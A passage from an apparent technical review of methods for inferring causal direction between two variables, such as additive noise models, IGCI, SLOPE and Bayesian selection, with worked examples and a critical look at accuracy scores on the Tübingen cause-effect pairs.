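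They also show that if the mechanism and noise are fixed, and the effect strictly increases or decreases with the noise, the exceptions, which are distributions of the cause that also satisfy the requirement in the backward direction, form a set of at most k + 2 dimensions. This limit is three for k = 1, matching what Hoyer and colleagues found, and four for the location-scale model. The theorem does not directly cover post-nonlinear models, because the distortion g is unknown and one cannot choose the right function of y in advance.

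Chen and colleagues stress that their condition concerns only the observed distribution and needs no assumptions about mechanisms or noise. But concluding that Y is the effect still requires assuming that percentile curves have the simple form in the causal direction.

### Discrete variables

The coins show that additive noise can also work for discrete variables. But Ni warns against assuming that LiNGAM applies to discrete data just because such data are never Gaussian. Its guarantee holds only if the data are a linear mixture of independent noise terms, and categories or counts often don't arise that way.

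Variables with only two values are the extreme case. Suppose Y = f(X) + noise, where Y must be 0 or 1 and the noise takes two different values. Adding the smaller noise value to f(X) must give 0 and adding the larger must give 1, so f(X) is the same for every X. With ordinary addition, X therefore cannot affect Y if there is any noise.

One solution is to let the sum wrap round, so that 1 + 1 = 0, an operation called XOR. Noise then flips the value with a fixed probability. The 100 towns of the first section fit this model in only one direction. A quarter of the high towns are warm and a quarter of the low towns are cold, so the chance of a flip does not depend on altitude. In reverse, the chance of a flip depends on temperature, since a third of the cold towns are low but only 18% of the warm towns are high. If half the towns had been high, with the same flip probability, the table would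 have fitted the model in both directions.

### Testing both directions

With real data, one has to estimate the function and then measure how much the residual depends on the predictor. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Fit a flexible curve that predicts Y from X, and another that predicts X from Y.
2. Subtract the predictions to obtain the residuals in each direction.
3. Measure the dependence of each set of residuals on its predictor, and choose the direction in which it is weaker.

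Correlation is useless for the third step, since a least-squares fit makes it zero in both directions. The common choice is the *Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion* (HSIC), which works with pairs of data points. It needs two *kernels*, k and l, which are functions that score how similar two values are. Let (U, V) and (U′, V′) be two independent draws from the same joint distribution. Then, with 𝔼 for the average,

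HSIC(U, V) = 𝔼[k(U, U′) l(V, V′)] + 𝔼[k(U, U′)] 𝔼[l(V, V′)] − 2𝔼[ 𝔼[k(U, U′) | U] 𝔼[l(V, V′) | V] ].

If U and V are independent, each of the three averages equals the product of the average similarities, so the terms cancel. If they are dependent, draws that are similar in U may also be unusually similar in V, and the terms generally do not cancel.

For the coins, a simple kernel is enough: similarity 1 if two values are equal and 0 if they are not. In the wrong direction, the predictor is Y and the residual is X − Y/2. Two draws agree on both with probability 1/4, on Y with probability 3/8 and on the residual with probability 3/8. The average in the last term is 1/8. So

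HSIC = 1/4 + 9/64 − 2/8 = 9/64.

In the true direction, two draws agree on X with probability 1/2, on E with probability 1/2, and on both with probability 1/4, so HSIC = 1/4 + 1/4 − 2/4 = 0.

Continuous measurements are almost never exactly equal, so the usual kernel for them is a bell-shaped function of the distance between two values. With this kernel, HSIC is zero if and only if the variables are independent. Estimating it from N data points requires a table K of the similarities between all pairs of predictor values and a table L of the similarities between all pairs of residuals. One subtracts row and column averages from K, multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by (N − 1)².

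The predictor and its residual have the same joint entropy in both directions, because each pair determines X and Y. Zhang and Hyvärinen show in the 2016 chapter that the residual is therefore more independent in the direction where the separate entropies of predictor and residual have the smaller sum. In the true direction, X and E have an entropy of 1 bit each, a total of 2. In the wrong direction, Y and the residual X − Y/2 have 1.5 bits each, a total of 3. The joint entropy is 2 bits in both cases, so predictor and residual share no information in the true direction and 1 bit in the wrong one. Estimating two separate entropies is easier than estimating a joint one, but Mooij and colleagues found that rounding in the data causes problems for many entropy estimators, while HSIC is robust to it.

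### Accepting a direction or only comparing

Hoyer and colleagues tested each direction separately and rejected it if its residuals were clearly dependent on the predictor. The test can therefore accept one direction, both or neither. In simulations with 300 points and Y = X + bX³ + noise, they could identify the direction even when X and the noise were Gaussian if the function was nonlinear enough, including when it was invertible.

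The test was also tried on real data. Each p-value below is the probability of seeing at least as much dependence between the residuals and the supposed cause if the two were independent, so a low value counts against that direction.

| Data | Direction matching cause or time | p-value | p-value in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Faithful geyser | Length of eruption → wait until the next | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
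| Abalone | Age → length | 0.19 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| German weather stations | Altitude → temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Old Faithful geyser | Wait → length of the next eruption | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

In the first two rows, the test accepts the expected direction and clearly rejects the other. For the weather stations, the test would reject both directions at the 2% level that Hoyer and colleagues used in their simulations, although one p-value is far larger than the other.

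Mooij and colleagues point out that a standard threshold for independence may be too strict, because an estimated curve is never quite right and its errors can make residuals depend on the predictor even in the true direction. They instead assume that an additive noise model holds in only one direction, and compare the HSIC values for the two directions. They prove that, under this assumption, the procedure finds the right direction as the sample grows, provided the estimated curves converge to the true ones and the kernel is fixed and suitable. The proof covers both using half the data for fitting and half for testing, and using the same data for both.

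The last row of the table shows the drawback of this solution. Hoyer and colleagues reject both directions and conclude that an additive noise model does not fit. Someone who compared only the p-values would choose the reverse direction, in which the length of an eruption causes the wait before it.

Both versions depend on a good fit. Ni notes that a poorly fitted curve can leave dependent residuals in the true direction, while a reverse regression may predict well and still be wrong. A curve that follows the data too closely can hide dependence and lead one to accept a false model. In the simulations of *Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models* (2021), the approach also failed when the noise was very small or very large.

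### More than two variables

With several variables, one could fit every possible graph and test whether the residuals are independent, but seven variables already have more than a billion possible graphs. *RESIT*, short for regression with subsequent independence test, avoids this search by first finding the variable that comes last in the causal order. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* introduces RESIT as an adaptation of an earlier algorithm.

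In the chain altitude → temperature → bills, predicting bills from altitude and temperature leaves only the noise in bills as the residual, which is independent of both predictors. Predicting temperature from altitude and bills generally leaves a residual that mixes the noise in temperature with the noise in bills, and it depends on bills. RESIT predicts each variable from all the others, puts the one whose residual depends least on its predictors last, removes it and repeats with the remaining variables. This gives an order, with arrows from every variable to all later ones. A second phase deletes each arrow that can be removed while keeping the residuals independent. The number of independence tests grows only with the square of the number of variables.

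With perfect regression and independence tests, RESIT recovers the whole graph, but under stricter conditions than for pairs. Suppose temperature is a curved function of altitude plus Gaussian noise, and bills are a curved function of altitude, plus a multiple of temperature, plus Gaussian noise. Among towns at the same altitude, temperature and bills form a linear Gaussian pair, so the arrow between them is reversible even though neither variable is Gaussian overall. The theorem therefore requires each arrow to be irreversible after fixing suitable other variables, but it replaces faithfulness with the weaker condition that no function is constant in any of its inputs.

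For post-nonlinear models, Zhang and Hyvärinen propose first using conditional independence to find the Markov equivalence class. They then fit the model to each graph in the class and check whether each variable's noise is independent of its direct causes. This avoids searching all graphs and uses residuals only to settle the directions that conditional independence leaves open.

The 2013 paper compares RESIT with LiNGAM and the PC algorithm on simulated data. The table gives the average number of errors per graph when each method has 500 data points. Each missing, extra, reversed or undirected link counts as one error.

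| Simulated data | RESIT | LiNGAM | PC | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 variables, linear, non-Gaussian | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 variables, curved, Gaussian noise | 0.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 15 variables, linear, non-Gaussian | 51.2 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 57.6 |
| 15 variables, curved, Gaussian noise | 10.1 | 21.4 | 13.9 | 56.1 |

The true graphs had on average as many arrows as variables, so an empty graph would have had about 4 errors in the first two rows and 15 in the others. With four variables, RESIT does well on both kinds of data, while LiNGAM does well only when effects are linear. PC is at a disadvantage here because it leaves some links undirected by design and because the version in the comparison used a test suited to linear Gaussian data.

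RESIT's error count of 51.2 is high, but many of the errors seem to be surplus arrows that the second phase failed to delete. Such arrows do little harm when one uses the graph to predict the effects of interventions. On the same data, the number of ordered pairs of variables for which those predictions would be wrong is 18 for RESIT, 14 for LiNGAM and 58 for a random graph.

The same paper adds a third variable, hours of sunshine, to the German weather stations. LiNGAM incorrectly outputs temperature as a cause of altitude, and PC outputs both temperature and sunshine as causes of altitude. RESIT correctly puts altitude first, with arrows to temperature and sunshine. It also draws an arrow from temperature to sunshine, although the paper describes the opposite direction as more plausible. The residuals for temperature are not clearly independent of the other two variables (p = 0.012), perhaps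 because temperature and sunshine influence each other through clouds, or because geographical location affects all three.

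## What follows if the cause is independent of the mechanism?

Additive noise models use the noise to find the causal direction, so they can't find it when there is no noise. If Y is exactly X² and X lies between 0 and 1, then X is exactly √Y, and the residuals are zero in both directions. Another family of methods can handle such cases by assuming instead that p(cause) and p(effect | cause) carry no information about each other. This assumption is called the *independence of cause and mechanism*.

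Independence between cause and mechanism differs from independence between random variables. Altitude and temperature are dependent, as comparing many weather stations shows. But a dataset contains only one distribution of altitudes and one relation between altitude and temperature, so there are no frequencies from which to test whether the distribution and the relation are independent. The assumption is that knowing the altitudes of Germany's weather stations would not help anyone guess how fast air cools with height.

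The example of the 100 towns in the first section shows why this independence might reveal causal direction. Suppose a second country has the same climate but more high ground.

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| High towns | 40% | 60% |
| Cold, among high towns | 75% | 75% |
| Cold, among low towns | 25% | 25% |
| Cold towns | 45% | 55% |
| High, among cold towns | 67% | 82% |
| High, among warm towns | 18% | 33% |

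Only one number changes in the direction from altitude to temperature (the first three rows), but all three change together in the opposite direction (the last three rows).

### Shared information as program length

To make "no information" precise, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, use *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K(s) of a string s is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints s and halts. A million zeros have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. The information that two strings share is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

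I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

up to a constant that does not depend on the strings. A long passage in common is not enough. If two people write down the same 1,000 binary digits, one of them seems to have copied, until somebody notices that the digits are those of π, which a short program can print.

The *algorithmic Markov condition* puts shared information in the place of statistical dependence. Given the shortest description of its direct causes, an object in the causal graph shares no further information with any object that it does not affect. This condition alone cannot orient a single arrow. As *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) points out, describing x and then y given x takes as many bits as describing y and then x given y. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore add a postulate about the distributions themselves: the shortest description of the joint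 distribution consists of separate descriptions of p(cause) and p(effect | cause). It follows that, again up to a constant,

K(p(cause)) + K(p(effect | cause)) ≤ K(p(effect)) + K(p(cause | effect)).

The left side equals the complexity of the joint distribution. The right side cannot be smaller, because the two backward parts also determine the joint distribution. The right side can be at most twice as large as the left.

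Janzing and Schölkopf apply the postulate to a cause with two equally likely values that shifts the average of a bell-shaped effect. Suppose, for instance, that a factory fills jars on two lines, A and B, equally often. Jars from A weigh 98 grams on average and jars from B 102 grams, with a standard deviation of 1 gram on each line. To describe how the line affects the weight, one needs three numbers: the midpoint of 100, the shift of 2 to either side and the spread of 1. Read backwards, the distribution of weights has two peaks and needs the same three numbers. The probability that a jar weighing w grams came from line B is

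1 / (1 + e^(−4(w − 100))),

which contains two more numbers, 100 and 4. Both follow from the first three, since 100 is the midpoint between the peaks and 4 is twice the shift divided by the squared spread. The backward parts therefore share information. If the curve were centred on 102 instead, the lighter half of the upper peak would come mostly from line A, and the jars from each line would no longer have a bell-shaped distribution of weights.

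This argument rejects the backward direction without comparing it to the forward one. If both directions fail, Janzing and Schölkopf conclude that neither graph is right and that there may be a hidden common cause, selection or feedback.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, a contradiction. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity but never shows that no shorter description exists. The meaning of complexity for a "true" probability is also unclear. A coin that lands heads with probability 1/π would count as simple, while one whose probability has patternless digits would count as infinitely complex. Janzing and Schölkopf suggest describing probabilities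 only to a limited accuracy, but admit that some unease remains. Practical methods replace Kolmogorov complexity with something computable.

### When the effect is an exact function of the cause

*Information-geometric causal inference*, or IGCI, replaces shared information with a correlation. Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, consider Y = f(X), where f is invertible. Scale both variables to run from 0 to 1, and let f increase from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1. The method assumes that the cause is not especially common where f is steep, or especially rare there:

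∫ log f′(x) p(x) dx = ∫ log f′(x) dx.

The two sides differ by the covariance of the log slope and the density of X over the interval from 0 to 1. Daniušis and colleagues call the justification of this equation "the most delicate part of our theory".

The rest of the derivation is short. The slope of f averages f(1) − f(0) = 1 over the interval. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of the log slope is at most the log of the average slope, which is 0. The right side is therefore at most 0, and so is the left side:

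C(X → Y) = ∫ log f′(x) p(x) dx ≤ 0,

with equality only if f is a straight line. At the corresponding point, the inverse function has slope 1/f′(x), so C(Y → X) = −C(X → Y), which is at least 0. The rule is to average the log slope over the data and choose the direction in which the average is negative.

Take f(x) = x² with X uniform between 0 and 1. The slope is 2x, so

C(X → Y) = ∫ log(2x) dx = log 2 − 1 ≈ −0.31,

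and C(Y → X) is about +0.31. The average log slope of √y over the whole interval, without weighting by the density of Y, is −0.19. The backward covariance is therefore 0.50, where the assumption requires zero. Half of all Y values lie below 0.25, which is where √y is steepest. If Y were the cause, its values would happen to cluster where the mechanism is most sensitive to them.

With real data, one sorts the points by x and uses the slopes between neighbours. For x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the slopes of x² are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, and their logs average −0.22, which has the right sign even with only five points.

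*Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (Janzing, Steudel and colleagues, 2014) gives a way to judge the strength of such evidence. If values of the supposed cause are drawn uniformly and independently of the function, the probability that the log slopes at those values add up to c or more is at most e^(−c). For twenty points with a backward average of 0.31, the sum is about 6.1, and the probability of a sum at least that large is at most about 0.2%. The calculation relies on the uniform draw. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) derives the same rule from a causal version of the old principle that alternatives are equally probable if nothing favours one over another.

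When the relation is noisy, the estimated slopes grow without limit as the sample grows, because neighbouring x-values get closer together while their y-values still differ by the noise. Daniušis and colleagues compensate by comparing the estimates for the two directions, but Janzing and colleagues describe attempts to extend the theory to noisy relations as only preliminary. Mooij and colleagues think the method works only when the noise is small enough and the curve bends enough.

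### Comparing prediction errors

*Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors* (Blöbaum, Janzing and colleagues, 2018) proposes a simpler rule for relations with a little noise. Both variables are put on the same scale and each is predicted from the other. The variable predicted with the smaller mean squared error is inferred to be the effect.

Treating the scatter plot as a thick line shows why this could work. The line's vertical width at a point is the error in predicting Y. Its horizontal width, the error in predicting X, is the vertical width divided by the slope. If the noise has the same variance everywhere, the mean squared error in predicting X is the mean squared error in predicting Y times the average of 1/slope² over the data. For example, if X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y = (X + X²)/2 plus slight noise, the slope rises from 1/2 to 3/2 and 1/slope² averages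 4/3, so the mean squared error is a third larger for predicting X than for predicting Y.

Blöbaum and colleagues assume that the function's slope is uncorrelated with the product of the cause's density and the noise variance. They prove that, as the noise shrinks to zero, the backward error is at least as large as the forward error, and that the two are equal only if the function is linear. Unlike in an additive noise model, the noise may depend on the cause. But the noise variance is part of the mechanism, so their assumption is not strictly that the cause and mechanism are independent. They defend the assumption by treating the function as a law of nature that persists while background conditions change.

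In their experiments, simple regression curves worked better than flexible ones, even though they probably missed the true shape. They speculate that a simple curve may fit tolerably in the causal direction and badly in the other, which would widen the gap between the two directions' errors.

### The choice of scale

Both of these rules need the variables to be on a common scale. The two obvious choices are to rescale each variable to run from 0 to 1 or to give each a variance of 1. In IGCI, this amounts to choosing a *reference distribution*, the shape that counts as having no irregularities, which is uniform for the first scale and Gaussian for the second. Daniušis and colleagues show that changing from the uniform to the Gaussian reference adds log σ_X − log σ_Y to the score C(X → Y), where σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations on the 0-to-1 scale.

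This can reverse the answer. Suppose X is uniform on [0, 1] and causes Y, with Y = √(x/2) for x up to 1/2 and Y = 1 − √((1 − x)/2) after that. Y then has a triangular distribution that peaks at 1/2. The standard deviations are 0.289 for X and 0.204 for Y, so the score rises by 0.35.

| | Range 0 to 1 | Variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| IGCI score C(X → Y) | −0.19: X causes Y | +0.15: Y causes X |
| Error predicting X ÷ error predicting Y (squared, slight noise) | 2: X causes Y | 1: no decision |

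A triangular distribution is closer to a bell shape than a flat one is, so Y looks like the undisturbed variable when the reference is Gaussian. Daniušis and colleagues found such contradictions between references surprisingly rare in their experiments. Mooij and colleagues say that choosing a reference is difficult, and that the inference problem is not well defined without one.

### Comparing description lengths

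Other methods stay closer to Kolmogorov complexity. The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle replaces the set of all programs with a chosen class of models. It adds the number of bits needed to describe a model to the number needed to describe the data given that model.

*Telling Cause from Effect by Local and Global Regression* (Marx and Vreeken, 2018) applies the principle in an algorithm called SLOPE. It fits a line, a cubic, an exponential or another simple curve, and counts the bits needed to describe the type of curve, its parameters (to a few digits each) and the residuals. Halving the typical residual saves one bit per data point. So with 1,000 points, a cubic that halves the error of a straight line saves 1,000 bits, while its two extra parameters take a few dozen bits to describe. If some X values occur repeatedly, SLOPE can also fit separate curves to the Y values at those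 X values, provided this shortens the total description. SLOPE takes the direction with the shorter total description as causal.

The total should include a description of the cause. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026) argue in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* that earlier methods hardly measure it. In SLOPE, the length of this description depends only on the number of points and the precision of the recorded values, not on the shape of the distribution. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on which regression fits better, as in Blöbaum and colleagues' rule. For four earlier methods, the part of the score that describes the cause predicted the direction of real pairs little better than chance.

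Brogueira and Figueiredo instead count the bits needed to store the values of the cause at a suitable level of detail. They take this level from a standard rule for the width of histogram bars, twice the range of the middle half of the data divided by the cube root of the sample size. For 1,000 values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the width is 2 × 0.5/10 = 0.1, which corresponds to a mean squared rounding error of 0.1²/12. The cost per value is then

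½ log₂(12/0.1²) ≈ 5.1 bits,

multiplied by the *information dimension*, which measures how fast a histogram's entropy grows as its bars get narrower. The dimension is 0 for a discrete variable and 1 for any variable with a density. For continuous variables, an exact calculation would therefore leave only the bar widths to distinguish cause from effect. If Y = X², the middle half of Y also covers a range of 0.5, and its values cost 5.1 bits too. Any difference in cost between X and Y would have to come from errors in estimating the dimension from a finite sample.

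The description of the mechanism depends on which curves are allowed. Brogueira and Figueiredo use polynomials up to the fifth degree, reciprocals, exponentials and logarithms. Suppose X causes Y through Y = √X, with very little noise. None of the allowed curves fits this exactly, but the backward relation X = Y² is allowed. As the noise shrinks, the backward description gets shorter without limit, and the method infers the wrong direction. IGCI infers the right direction if X is uniform, with a score of −0.19.

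### Averaging over a prior

A Bayesian can allow every mechanism but treat some as more probable than others. In *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2023) give each direction one prior over p(cause) and a separate prior over p(effect | cause). The separate priors express the independence of cause and mechanism, because learning one distribution then reveals nothing about the other. The method compares the two directions by their *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the data averaged over the priors.

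The 100 towns make a small test case. The best-fitting model in each direction gives the table the same probability, so maximum likelihood cannot choose between them. Now suppose that, in the altitude-first model, the share of high towns and the two chances of being cold have independent uniform priors, and treat the temperature-first model in the same way. Most terms cancel, and the ratio of the marginal likelihoods is

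(46 × 56)/(41 × 61) ≈ 1.03

in favour of altitude as the cause. The numbers are the totals for cold, warm, high and low towns, each plus one. This is almost no evidence, and more data would not help, since 1,000 towns in the same proportions also give 1.03. If the probabilities behind such tables really came from these priors, the method would choose the wrong direction 39% of the time even with unlimited data.

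The slight preference also depends on the prior. The cause is described by s, the share of high towns in one model and of cold towns in the other. If the prior for s is proportional to s(1 − s) instead of uniform, the ratio is exactly 1 for every table.

Dhir and colleagues prove that when both directions can produce the same distributions, the marginal likelihoods agree on all data only if each pair of separate priors remains separate when rewritten for the opposite direction. In the linear Gaussian case, one known family of priors has this property. Other priors favour a direction, but changing the units of measurement can change the answer. Scaling both variables to variance 1 and using the same prior in both directions removes the preference, so the method correctly leaves the direction undecided.

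A flexible model for continuous data treats the effect as an unknown function of the cause and unobserved Gaussian noise, so the noise need not be additive. On 100 datasets of 1,000 points generated from this model, the estimated error rate was about zero. In theory the error rate is ½(1 − TV), where the *total variation distance* TV is 0 if the two causal directions generate datasets with identical probabilities and 1 if they never generate the same dataset.

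That figure depends on the assumption that real datasets are generated from the same prior. If they are not, the true error rate can differ from the estimate by up to half the sum of two such distances, one for each causal direction. Each is the distance between the real distribution of datasets and the modelled one. This bound is useful only when the two distributions are close. Over 1,000 points, even a small discrepancy per point can push both distances close to 1, and the bound then allows any error rate.

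### Causes tuned to their mechanisms

The assumption is most plausible when nobody could have adjusted the cause or the mechanism to suit the other. For example, the people who chose the sites of Germany's weather stations had no influence on how air cools with height. Blöbaum and colleagues expect the assumption to fail where a designer looked at the distribution of the cause before choosing the function, or where natural processes adapted one to the other over a long time. An example would be an eye that evolved to be most sensitive to the most common levels of brightness.

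Exam grading provides a case with simple numbers. Suppose marks X run from 0 to 1 with density 2x, so that high marks are common, and the exam board converts each mark to a percentile rank Y, the share of candidates with a lower mark. Then Y = X², the same curve as before, and marks cause ranks. But the average log slope is now

∫ 2x log(2x) dx = log 2 − ½ ≈ +0.19,

so IGCI concludes that ranks cause marks. The slope of a percentile curve always equals the density of the marks, so the curve is steep exactly where marks are common, and the score can never be negative.

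No refinement of the rule could fix this using the same data, because the joint distribution would be identical if Y were uniform and caused X = √Y, with no exam board involved. Someone who already knows that marks cause ranks can still learn from the correlation. Janzing and Schölkopf would infer a further causal link between the distribution of marks and the conversion curve, and in this case the exam board is that link.

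## How often are these methods right on real cause–effect pairs?

Testing whether noise is usually additive, or whether causes are usually independent of mechanisms, requires many pairs of variables whose causal direction is known. Nearly all researchers use a collection called the Tübingen cause–effect pairs. It began as eight datasets for a competition at a 2008 workshop, and Mooij and colleagues expanded it to 100 pairs from 37 datasets, on subjects from weather to engineering. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Database with cause-effect pairs*, which officially hosts the collection, now contains 108 pairs.

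### Labels and weights

For many pairs, nobody could run an experiment to check the direction. Mooij and colleagues therefore chose pairs whose direction seemed obvious from the meaning of the variables, and usually defended that direction by imagining an intervention. These arguments vary in strength, as three examples show.

- **Altitude and precipitation.** Building an artificial mountain would bring more rain, because air cools as it rises over high ground. So altitude is the cause.
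- **Age and length of abalone.** Nobody can set an animal's age, so waiting has to serve as the intervention. Surgery that shortened the shell wouldn't make the animal younger. But the dataset records the number of rings in the shell as a stand-in for age, and changing an animal's length might change its rings. The label assumes that every animal grew naturally.
- **Age and hourly wage.** Waiting is a poor intervention here, because the economy changes over a working life. Mooij and colleagues suggest a forged certificate of employment instead, which would add apparent experience.

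Other labels are more doubtful. In one pair, the daily return on Hang Seng Bank's shares is labelled the cause of the return on HSBC's, although market news presumably moves both. In another, a car's weight is labelled the cause of its fuel consumption, but designers also put more powerful engines in heavier cars. Mooij and colleagues accept that confounding and selection may contribute to the dependence in some pairs, and the database's web page includes a warning that some labels could be wrong.

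Many pairs also resemble each other. Seven of them relate the age of the same abalone to different measures of size, so a method that is right about one is likely to be right about the rest. To correct for this, Mooij and colleagues give each dataset a total weight of 1, split equally among its pairs. Each abalone pair therefore gets a weight of 1/7, while the Old Faithful pair gets 1. A method that got all seven abalone pairs right and the Old Faithful pair wrong would score 88% without weights and 50% with them. The weights of all 100 pairs add up to only 37.

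### The 2016 comparison

Mooij and colleagues' 2016 comparison is still the baseline for later work. They tested 37 variants of two families of methods, additive noise models and IGCI, on the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers.

They also simulated four collections of 100 pairs, with 1,000 points per pair. Each pair had its own randomly generated curve and distributions. The noise was a second input to the curve rather than being added to its output, and both variables had some measurement error, so even the simulated data violated the additive noise model. The first collection was the default, the second added a confounder about as strong as the causal effect, the third had little noise, and the fourth had a nearly Gaussian cause and nearly additive Gaussian noise.

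Each method received two scores. Accuracy is the weighted share of correct decisions when a method has to decide every pair. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) also takes confidence into account. The method gives each pair a number that is positive if it favours X → Y, negative if it favours Y → X, and further from zero the more confident the method is. The AUC is the probability that a random pair in which X is the cause has a higher number than a random pair in which Y is the cause. Suppose the numbers are 5 and −1 for two pairs in which X is the cause, and 1 and −4 for two in which Y is. Half the decisions are right. But 5 is higher than both 1 and −4, and −1 is higher than −4, so three of the four comparisons are right and the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average.

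The additive noise methods that measure dependence with HSIC were the most reliable, with accuracies between 63% and 85% across the real and simulated collections. On the real pairs, Hoyer and colleagues' original version had an accuracy of 63 ± 10% and an AUC of 0.74 ± 0.05. A variant that used an entropy estimate instead of HSIC was more accurate (69 ± 10%) but had a lower AUC (0.68 ± 0.06). Variants that assumed Gaussian distributions did well on the low-noise and nearly Gaussian simulations but hardly better than chance on the real pairs.

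IGCI's accuracy varied widely. Most versions that scaled both variables from 0 to 1 beat chance on the real pairs but not on the simulated ones. With a Gaussian reference, accuracy on simulated data ranged from below chance to above 90%. Mooij and colleagues then added noise with a standard deviation of one billionth to the real data. The HSIC methods were robust to this, but the original IGCI methods on the 0-to-1 scale fell to chance. This is probably because the noise separates values that were equal in the rounded data, and the slope between two points a billionth apart can be enormous. Earlier papers had reported accuracies of around 80% for IGCI, on fewer pairs and with less cautious weights.

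One of the IGCI variants that did best on the real pairs just divides each variable's standard deviation by its range and calls the variable with the larger ratio the cause. Evenly spread variables have a large ratio. Several causes in the collection, such as the hour of the day and the day of the year, are evenly spread because of how people sampled them, so the rule may partly detect sampling habits. The rule did no better than chance on the simulated data.

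### Comparison with a coin toss

The ± 10% is roughly a 68% confidence interval. For 37 independent pairs, a 95% interval would run from about 45% to 78%, which includes 50%. Tossing a coin for each pair would give at least 23 right answers out of 37 (62%) with a probability of 9%. Mooij and colleagues compared 37 methods, and if all of them were coin tosses, we would expect three or four to do that well.

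They concluded that the collection was too small to show that any of the methods beats chance. With a standard correction for the number of methods, an accuracy of 65% would become significant only with about 120 weighted pairs. The AUC of 0.74 may be less convincing than it looks. It exceeds 0.5 by almost five times its margin of uncertainty, 0.05, but by a standard approximation that margin corresponds to 95 independent pairs, and 37 would give about 0.08. The best evidence that the result wasn't luck is that the same method also did well on all four simulated collections.

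### Later scores

The highest well-known result came from SLOPE, the algorithm that compares description lengths. Marx and Vreeken reported that its weighted accuracy on 98 pairs was 81.7%, with undecided pairs counting half, against 56% to 71% for four other methods. SLOPE was right on all 34 of the pairs with its highest confidence scores. They also made ten new pairs from measurements of 82 semiconductor materials. SLOPE and IGCI each got nine right, while two additive noise methods got four and five. But all ten pairs have the same effect, an energy difference, and use the same set of materials, so the Tübingen rule would count them as a single pair.

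Other researchers could not fully reproduce SLOPE's score. *One Ruler* (2026) tests several methods under a single protocol, with the official weights, no tuning and a decision on every pair. Under this protocol, SLOPE's own code reaches 77.2%. *One Ruler* attributes the 82.4% in SLOPE's first publication to leaving out undecided pairs. Brogueira and Figueiredo obtained 71.5% for SLOPE in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) and 73.3% in their 2026 comparison of 21 methods.

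Scores for additive noise vary even more. The original AUC was 0.74, but Dhir and colleagues list 0.64. Brogueira and Figueiredo report 0.62 in one paper and 0.45 in another, where they used a faster independence test.

*Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) compares the likelihoods of additive noise models in the two directions. *FoundCause* (2026) introduces a neural network pretrained to predict causal graphs from data.

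| Method | Source of the score | Accuracy | AUC | Pairs, weights and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise with HSIC | Mooij and colleagues | 63% | 0.74 | 95 pairs, weighted |
| SLOPE | Marx and Vreeken | 81.7% | – | 98 pairs, weighted; undecided pairs count half |
| SLOPE | *One Ruler* | 77.2% | – | Official weights; no tuning; every pair decided |
| SLOPE | Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2026 | 73.3% | 0.81 | Weighted; original code |
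| LOCI (location-scale) | Same | 61.5% | 0.57 | Same |
| HECI (noise of varying spread) | Same | 70.5% | 0.75 | Same |
| Rate-distortion description length | Same | 71.9% | 0.82 | Weighted; best of four versions |
| Bayesian model selection | Dhir and colleagues | – | 0.78 | Equal numbers of pairs in each direction |
| Likelihood-ratio test | *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* | 66.3% | – | 98 pairs; a second version scores 54.1% |
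| SynthNN | Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025 | 67.0% | 0.71 | Synthetic training data fitted to Tübingen scores |
| FoundCause | *FoundCause* | 68.4% | – | 102 pairs, weighted; 76.5% without weights |

Among methods that did not train on the collection, the best weighted accuracy under a common protocol is therefore between about 70% and 77%, and the best AUC is 0.82. This is stronger evidence than was available in 2016. Random guessing would get at least 27 of 37 pairs right (73%) about once in 260 attempts, although the chance of at least one such score in 21 independent attempts is 8%. The order of the leading methods means little, since SLOPE's lead of 1.4 percentage points over the rate-distortion method equals about half of one dataset.

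### A hundred pairs, reused for a decade

Some of the differences between papers come from scoring. According to *One Ruler*, published results use from 95 to 108 pairs. Chen and colleagues removed nine pairs, mostly because the variables were discrete, and warn that this may have lowered the scores of the methods they compared with their own. Weighting the pairs can matter even more. FoundCause is far ahead of every method in its comparison when the pairs are unweighted, but weighting drops it to third place, behind HECI and SLOPPY. Weighting raises the score of SLOPPY, a successor to SLOPE, from 60.3% to 69.8%.

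Tuning is harder to correct for. *One Ruler* objects that researchers often choose models and settings after seeing how they perform on these pairs. Some models were also trained on the collection. Brogueira and Figueiredo discount the results of three methods for this reason, including GRCI, a location-scale method with a reported accuracy of 82%.

They make the same objection to Dhir and colleagues' Bayesian method, but it seems weaker there. To compute marginal likelihoods, the method fits a model to each pair's measurements without using the true direction, and every method that fits a curve does something similar.

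Brogueira and Figueiredo also had to choose a rule for the width of histogram bars in their own method, and they tried four. The one they made the default has an AUC of 0.82, while the other three have AUCs of 0.75 or 0.76. They justify the default because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. That is a reasonable argument, but the pairs used to compare the rules can't independently confirm the choice.

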